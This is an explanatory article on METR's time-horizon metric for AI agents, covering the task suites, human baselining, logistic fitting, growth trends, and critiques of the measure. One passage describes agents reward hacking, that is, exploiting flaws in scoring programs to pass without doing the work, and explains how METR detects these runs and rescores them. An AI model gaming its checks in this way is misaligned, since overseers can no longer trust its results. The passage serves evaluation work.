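# METR's time horizon: measuring AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete

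## What is a time horizon, and how does METR calculate it?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It tests what AI systems can do with little human help and studies the risk that people could lose control of the most capable ones. In March 2025, METR introduced a measure called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task. A system with a two-hour time horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a human professional two hours.

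*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method and applies it to models released since 2019. It found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which a model earns a percentage score. METR objected that nobody could say what such a score meant for work outside the test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI capabilities were clearly rising fast, yet the same systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Also, once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it no longer tells them apart (this is called saturation), and researchers move to a harder test with its own scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on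 METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that people could see a lot of progress between the simple tests of 2017 and the much harder ones of 2025, but had no single axis to plot it on. Human working time provides that axis, because it can measure both a five-second question and an eight-hour project.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gave Rein the example of multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein agreed that the measure leaves out expertise and said that METR wants it to. Many benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models now do very well on those benchmarks while still failing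 at tasks any office worker could manage. He hoped that leaving out expertise brings the measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this idea is hard to define precisely. METR gave a similar reason in its announcement, writing that agents seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than they lacked the skill for any single step.

The data give this choice some support. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8, so task length accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in success. The remaining fifth affects how to interpret a time horizon, as the later discussion of GPT-5 shows.

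### The tasks

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks used | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the tasks. Rein and colleagues described the full collection in a separate 2025 paper, with 189 tasks and 563 timed human attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours. Each task consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a scoring program that returns a number between 0 and 1. An agent can solve every task by typing commands and editing text. METR wanted realistic pieces of work that a professional with a few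 years' experience could finish, whereas many recent benchmarks are designed to be as hard as possible.

RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours long and SWAA tasks take at most thirty seconds, so only HCAST covers the range in between, where the horizons of most models from 2023 to 2025 fall. HCAST also includes the few tasks longer than eight hours.

METR added SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and these models fail all of them, so they would have no measurable horizon on HCAST alone. METR wrote 71 very short questions for SWAA without running any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one human had failed. Most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, so there are still few tasks with lengths between the two collections, and a horizon in that range is harder to measure.

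A typical SWAA question gives four file names, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", and asks which file most likely contains a password. A person needs a few seconds to answer. In a medium-length HCAST task, which takes 56 minutes, the agent gets example files in two data formats and must infer the rules for converting one into the other, then write a Python script that does the conversion. One of the longest tasks, at eight hours, requires a thirty-fold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to write custom code for a graphics processor and preserve every function of the original program.

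METR does not count a series of short, separate tasks as one long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current results, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A good example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

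METR has since expanded the suite. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version (METR, 2026). METR also repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or a scoring program that was easy to cheat. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks, 157 of them from HCAST. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results accompanied by a further suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

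### Human time

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. It calls each timed attempt a baseline and the people baseliners. The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other baseliners. METR's own employees did the SWAA baselines in a web application built for the purpose, because some of these questions take less than two seconds and the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead.

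METR calculates the human time of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times are heavily skewed, and one very slow person could dominate an ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, writing for METR (2026), estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

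METR's treatment of failures is more contentious. Baseliners made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and only 286 succeeded. METR discards the rest. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of these people failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored, or giving up early because the payment scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task. That is reasonable, but discarding failures makes a hard task that only the quickest people finish look shorter than it is. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues accept that this could lead them to understate what the models can do.

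METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were agents. It was about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons it dropped the failures. Even so, the figure is a good reason not to read an eight-hour horizon as "as good as a person with eight hours".

For RE-Bench, baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR sets the human time at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the success threshold somewhat. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable baselines, METR's researchers estimated the time from looser trial runs and from similar tasks with known times. As ErnestScribbler (2026) points out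 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the later calculation treats all these times as exactly known, though they are not.

All these times come from baseliners who have never seen the code before. An employee who maintains the code would often be much faster, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

### The agents' attempts

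A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. METR calls the combination an agent. In the basic scaffold of the 2025 paper, the model writes a command and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 did poorly with this scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one, in which the model proposes six possible commands and rates each twice, and the scaffold executes the best-rated one. METR develops its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks to avoid tuning them to the test. It did not try very hard to get the best performance from every model, and it regards its results as a reasonable lower bound.

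An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR ran each agent on each task about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times in its more recent evaluations. METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Where the scoring program gives partial credit, METR converts the score to one or the other using a threshold that represents human performance.

An agent may also reach the threshold by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the run records for signs of this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. They also check that the agent had a large enough budget of text. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, even though the runs should need only about a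 day.

### From successes and failures to a single number

By this stage METR has a human time for every task and a success rate for every agent on every task. It then fits a logistic curve, a standard statistical tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to each agent's results. With t for the human time in minutes and p for the probability that the agent succeeds, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

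The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task doubles in length, so the log-odds fall by β with every doubling. The larger β is, the faster the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. α shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks.

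The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. Some HCAST tasks are closely related, such as a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of sixteen has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

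The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which makes α about 4.14 with task length in minutes. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or a probability of about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the probability is about 23%.

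| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Divided by 0.6, that is 2.31 doublings below the two-hour mark, or about 24 minutes. METR publishes this 80% time horizon alongside the 50% figure. The invented agent is not far from a real one: GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the figures from METR that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed, and these imply a β just under 0.6. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms throughout, so the same slope appears there as roughly 0.87.)

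The gap between the two horizons depends entirely on β. If the invented agent had a β of 1.2, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would rise to about 54 minutes. Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, a change in results at one end also moves the other end, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

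The method also differs from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which estimates a question's difficulty from how test-takers perform on it. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans, and assumes that each doubling of that time makes the task harder for the agent by the same amount. This gives the result a unit that people understand, and a new model's results leave the horizons of earlier ones unchanged. But the assumption is only partly true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes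 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What the number does not mean

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human. The most common mistake is to think it means the agent can work alone for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not report agents' running times, which also depend on the company that hosts the model.

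An agent can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by another research group, incorrectly describes the horizon at the start as the longest task an agent can do, but then explains the fit correctly.

One also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. The hypothetical agent above fails about one in four half-hour tasks. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. METR cannot tell from its suite which tasks meet that standard. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling the horizon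 also does not double the share of work an agent can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and a person will need longer to fix each failure.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's own time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and knowing how long a task takes people isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5 will always fail it.

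## How fast has the horizon grown, and how certain is that?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its 50% time horizon is about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in less than three years, although Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could plausibly be as short as 5 hours or as long as 66 hours.

| Model | Released | Task suite | 50% time horizon |
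|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | TH2 | about a work week |

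Nguyen and Fithian give the GPT-4 figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model in METR's March 2025 paper. GPT-5 was a modest step up from the models just before it. tdo lists xAI's Grok 4 at 110 minutes and OpenAI's o3 at 92 minutes. METR's paper puts o3 at 110 minutes, so estimates for the same model can differ by about a fifth. The Opus 4.5 figure is the one AXRP quotes. Huckins (2026) reported in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* that its true value could be anywhere from 2 to 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

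### The doubling time

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year, across models released between 2019 and early 2025. METR found that an exponential fitted these horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because such a curve looks just like an exponential until growth slows. The data show no slowdown yet, so tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the curve's predicted ceiling.

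Growth then sped up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He was writing partly to explain why he had become less impressed, since he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by that summer but saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps. A few months later, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post about the figures from Time Horizon 1.1, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

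Estimates for short periods like these depend heavily on the last few models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months apart, and the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 12 hours between them, which is 3.8 doublings, or one every three months. The doubling time would be over four months if the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really 5.3 hours, and under two months if it was 66 hours. A trend line through many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but the most recent points still strongly affect its slope. Jonas Moss made a related objection in a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that METR's data aren't enough to distinguish between different growth trajectories.

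Other benchmarks offer some independent support for the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models for these subjects because a computer can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived. The speed-up since 2024 is probably real for the kind of work METR tests, but it may be smaller for other work.

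### Time Horizon 1.1 and the March 2026 correction

In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and, at the same time, the software for running them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 previously measured models, and these generally lie within the old confidence intervals. METR left out models that were no longer available, models that had been far behind the best of their time, and the earliest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. Any trend line going back to 2019 therefore still relies on the old task suite for its first points.

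Individual models' horizons changed little relative to their confidence intervals, but recent progress was about 20% faster when measured on the new suite. This can happen if the revisions slightly lower the estimates for older models and slightly raise those for newer ones. Each estimate can then stay within its interval while the trend line gets steeper.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in a statistical fit that discourages extreme values. The horizon METR first published for Opus 4.6 in February was 14 hours 30 minutes, and after the correction it was about 12 hours. Regularization usually makes a fitted curve flatter. For a model that succeeds at most tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so a small technical choice can add hours to the horizon. The same choice would matter much less for a model in the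 middle of the range.

### Running out of difficult tasks

Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even after the January update, the longest took about 30 hours. Once a model completes nearly every task shorter than a working day, its horizon depends on a small number of long tasks.

METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its data, refits the curve to each one and records how much the horizon varies. If a model fails only a handful of tasks, a sample that omits several of them gives a much longer horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided for this reason. The central estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. The upper end is also more than twice the length of the longest task, so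 METR has no observations near that length.

Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She pointed out that long tasks are scarce and that their human completion times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. A month later METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. At that point METR had no horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

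In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR judged the improvement to be roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. With the task results alone, METR could not have ruled out a much larger improvement.

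METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. About four people typically attempt each task, so ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,600 hours of specialists' time, about as much as all 563 timed attempts in the original HCAST collection took. Many attempts would also fail and yield no usable time.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's TH2 results on November 20, 2026, under a title that describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates rather than measured times.

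Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as roughly four months. Both figures are too uncertain for such a small difference to be evidence of further acceleration. The update is better evidence that growth has not slowed.

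A work week of about 40 hours also falls inside the interval METR gave Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR could not have confidently distinguished these two models with the old suite, which is the practical reason for a new one even if its human times are rough.

But errors in the estimated task times could distort the growth rate. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its week-long tasks by a factor of two, while its times for shorter tasks are correct. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If one of those doublings is an artifact of the overestimate, 2.3 remain, and the true doubling time is about five months. That would still be faster than the old seven-month trend, so the error would have to be considerably larger than twofold to account for the whole recent speed-up.

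### Whose working time?

Some task times in the older suites are also guesses. For 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR could not get a usable time from its baseliners and used an expert's estimate. In a reanalysis published on LessWrong on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler examined how much such weaknesses matter. He replaced the single human time for each task with a range of plausible values and recalculated everything that depends on those times.

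The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

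The last row covers the possibility that METR's baseliners are, as a group, unusually fast or slow. A 2.3-fold error in either direction would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time because it applies to every model equally. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 both double, and the ratio between them stays the same.

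That reasoning fails if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the horizon would really be growing faster than METR reports. He could not test this and has asked METR for the data. METR says that its baseliners for software tasks have more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity, but it is unknown whether experience also varies with task length.

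A common complaint is that METR's baseliners are new to each task, so their times are probably too long for an experienced employee. METR agrees but says the comparison is fair because the AI agents lack the same background knowledge. That is a good answer for comparing agents with newly hired contractors, but the published horizons are too long for a company deciding whether an agent can replace its experienced staff. The horizons may also be too short for newcomers, since METR ignores failed human attempts, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

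### Does every doubling represent the same amount of progress?

Human time could be accurate to the minute and still be a poor guide to difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, and let the data determine the relationship. In their simpler model, the probability p that an AI system completes a task with human time t is:

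log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of the AI system, and β is the same for all 26 systems, whereas METR's main method fits a separate β for each. The new element is f, a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve cannot fall as tasks get longer, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's.

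Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. It allows for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated attempts at one task. Repeated attempts have very similar results. According to the simple logistic model, if attempts were independent, an AI system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

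To test whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

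The reason is the flat stretch in f between 2 and 30 minutes, where a tiny gain in ability can greatly lengthen the horizon. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at every task length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

Most of METR's chart holds up despite this. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same curves, and the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has all been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their method does not use release dates, which could build such a trend into the results. They also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task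 length, even though the measure's main attraction is that it is expressed in minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's data end at tasks of about 30 hours. They warn that beyond this length difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply, and that a straight-line fit would not detect either change. TH2 extends into this range. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI agents than day-long ones, the horizon could jump from a day to a week with little improvement in the agents.

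Gregory Lewis takes the objection further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that describing AI as improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. A small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a huge gain in capability or almost none. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but not that they can show how much better one model is than another.

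Nguyen and Fithian only partly answer this. They find that difficulty rises evenly above 30 minutes, but they measure difficulty by the log-odds of success, and Lewis could ask why equal steps in log-odds should count as equal steps in capability. A doubling time of four months is still a meaningful claim about the length of tasks that agents can complete. Concluding from it that "AI is getting better at an accelerating rate" requires an assumption about how much capability each doubling adds, which METR's measurements cannot show.

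## Does the measure carry over to other fields and to everyday work?

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The figure could be very different in other fields. Tamay Besiroglu has observed that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimates horizons for mathematics, science questions, computer use, self-driving and several other fields. METR used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way of estimating how long each task takes a person, and it ran almost no new experiments.

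METR's usual method needs a result for every task, but most public scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, METR could still estimate both the horizon and the slope β. If it had only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6, about the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. For example, suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 15 minutes and the other half take an hour. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at 86% of the short tasks and 65% of the long ones, which averages to about 75%, so METR would estimate a two-hour horizon for a model with that overall score.

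On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave results within 25% of the full method's. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The true β there is much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut overestimated how fast the horizon was growing.

The human times are rougher estimates than those in METR's main work. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, which were the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

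| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (clicking and typing in ordinary programs and websites) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured from distance between driver takeovers | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

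The first group had time horizons of about 100 minutes, while computer use had horizons of one to two and a half minutes. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the reason. The creators of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found them in more than 75% of the failures they sampled. But models also had very short horizons on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking may not explain everything. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which puts computer use about two years behind at four months per doubling.

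For self-driving, METR used owners' reports of how far a Tesla travels before the driver has to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averages an hour between takeovers has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla's progress better than that of autonomous driving as a whole.

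METR found exponential or faster growth in every field where it could calculate a trend. That is good evidence that its software results were not a fluke, but the choice of fields favors AI because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. METR also had very little data on fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields generally catch up.

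Some later evidence on cybersecurity comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. One simulation isn't enough to calculate a time horizon, but 20 hours is in the same range as METR's figures for the strongest models of early 2026.

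### Why METR could not calculate a horizon for video

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR excludes a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, β is below 0.25, meaning the odds of failure rise by less than 28% each time the task doubles in length.

Video questions fail this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its score kept falling at that rate, it would not reach 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Calling that a 17-hour horizon would make no sense, because a person can skip through the footage and answer in much less time.

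METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the work. For example, a question about a three-hour film may still depend on two short scenes.

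This fits David Rein's hope that the time a task takes people roughly tracks the number of actions it requires. METR could not find timings of people answering the video questions and used the length of the video instead, so this does not show that human time fails as a measure for video.

The failure on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with known prices, is harder to explain. METR was surprised to find no significant relationship between the jobs' price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, even though one might expect more expensive jobs to be harder. Price, like video length, is a poor substitute for measuring how long people take to do a task.

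### Clean tasks and messy work

Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues listed five differences in the 2025 paper. A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for judgment. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and its surroundings generally change only when it changes them.

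METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. Agents did worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that no model in the paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of these tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result.

He is right that the published horizon would probably be shorter if METR used only messy tasks. But the 30% figure applies to models from early 2025 or earlier, and if the messier tasks also take people longer, their length could explain part of the shortfall. A low success rate in one year also doesn't show how fast agents are improving at messy work.

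Witkin also doubts that the results reflect ability alone. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to METR's records. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorized answers would raise the success rate on some tasks but not others, which would distort the curve in ways that are hard to predict.

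His most damaging evidence concerns the human times. METR found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its baseliners on problems from METR's code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who maintains the code between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes.

METR answers that the agents are just as new to the project. But METR also says that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work, and so concedes most of Witkin's point.

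Witkin also argues that the growth rate is unreliable. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the horizon has grown more slowly than it appears. But his own evidence also shows an error in the opposite direction. METR watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they often spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would shorten the short tasks most and make growth look faster. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors.

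### Human reviewers and working developers

Code that passes every automatic test may still not be worth keeping. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It also looked at SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real open-source software and automatic tests check the result. *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's work, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, for reasons such as poor quality and ignoring the project's conventions.

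If maintainers rejected half of the work that passes automatic tests, whatever the task length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time to produce acceptable work half the time. METR's curve never quite reaches a 100% success rate, so the agent would have no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably accept small changes more often than large ones, so the horizon would shrink rather than disappear. A fair comparison would also have to account for how often maintainers reject changes written by people.

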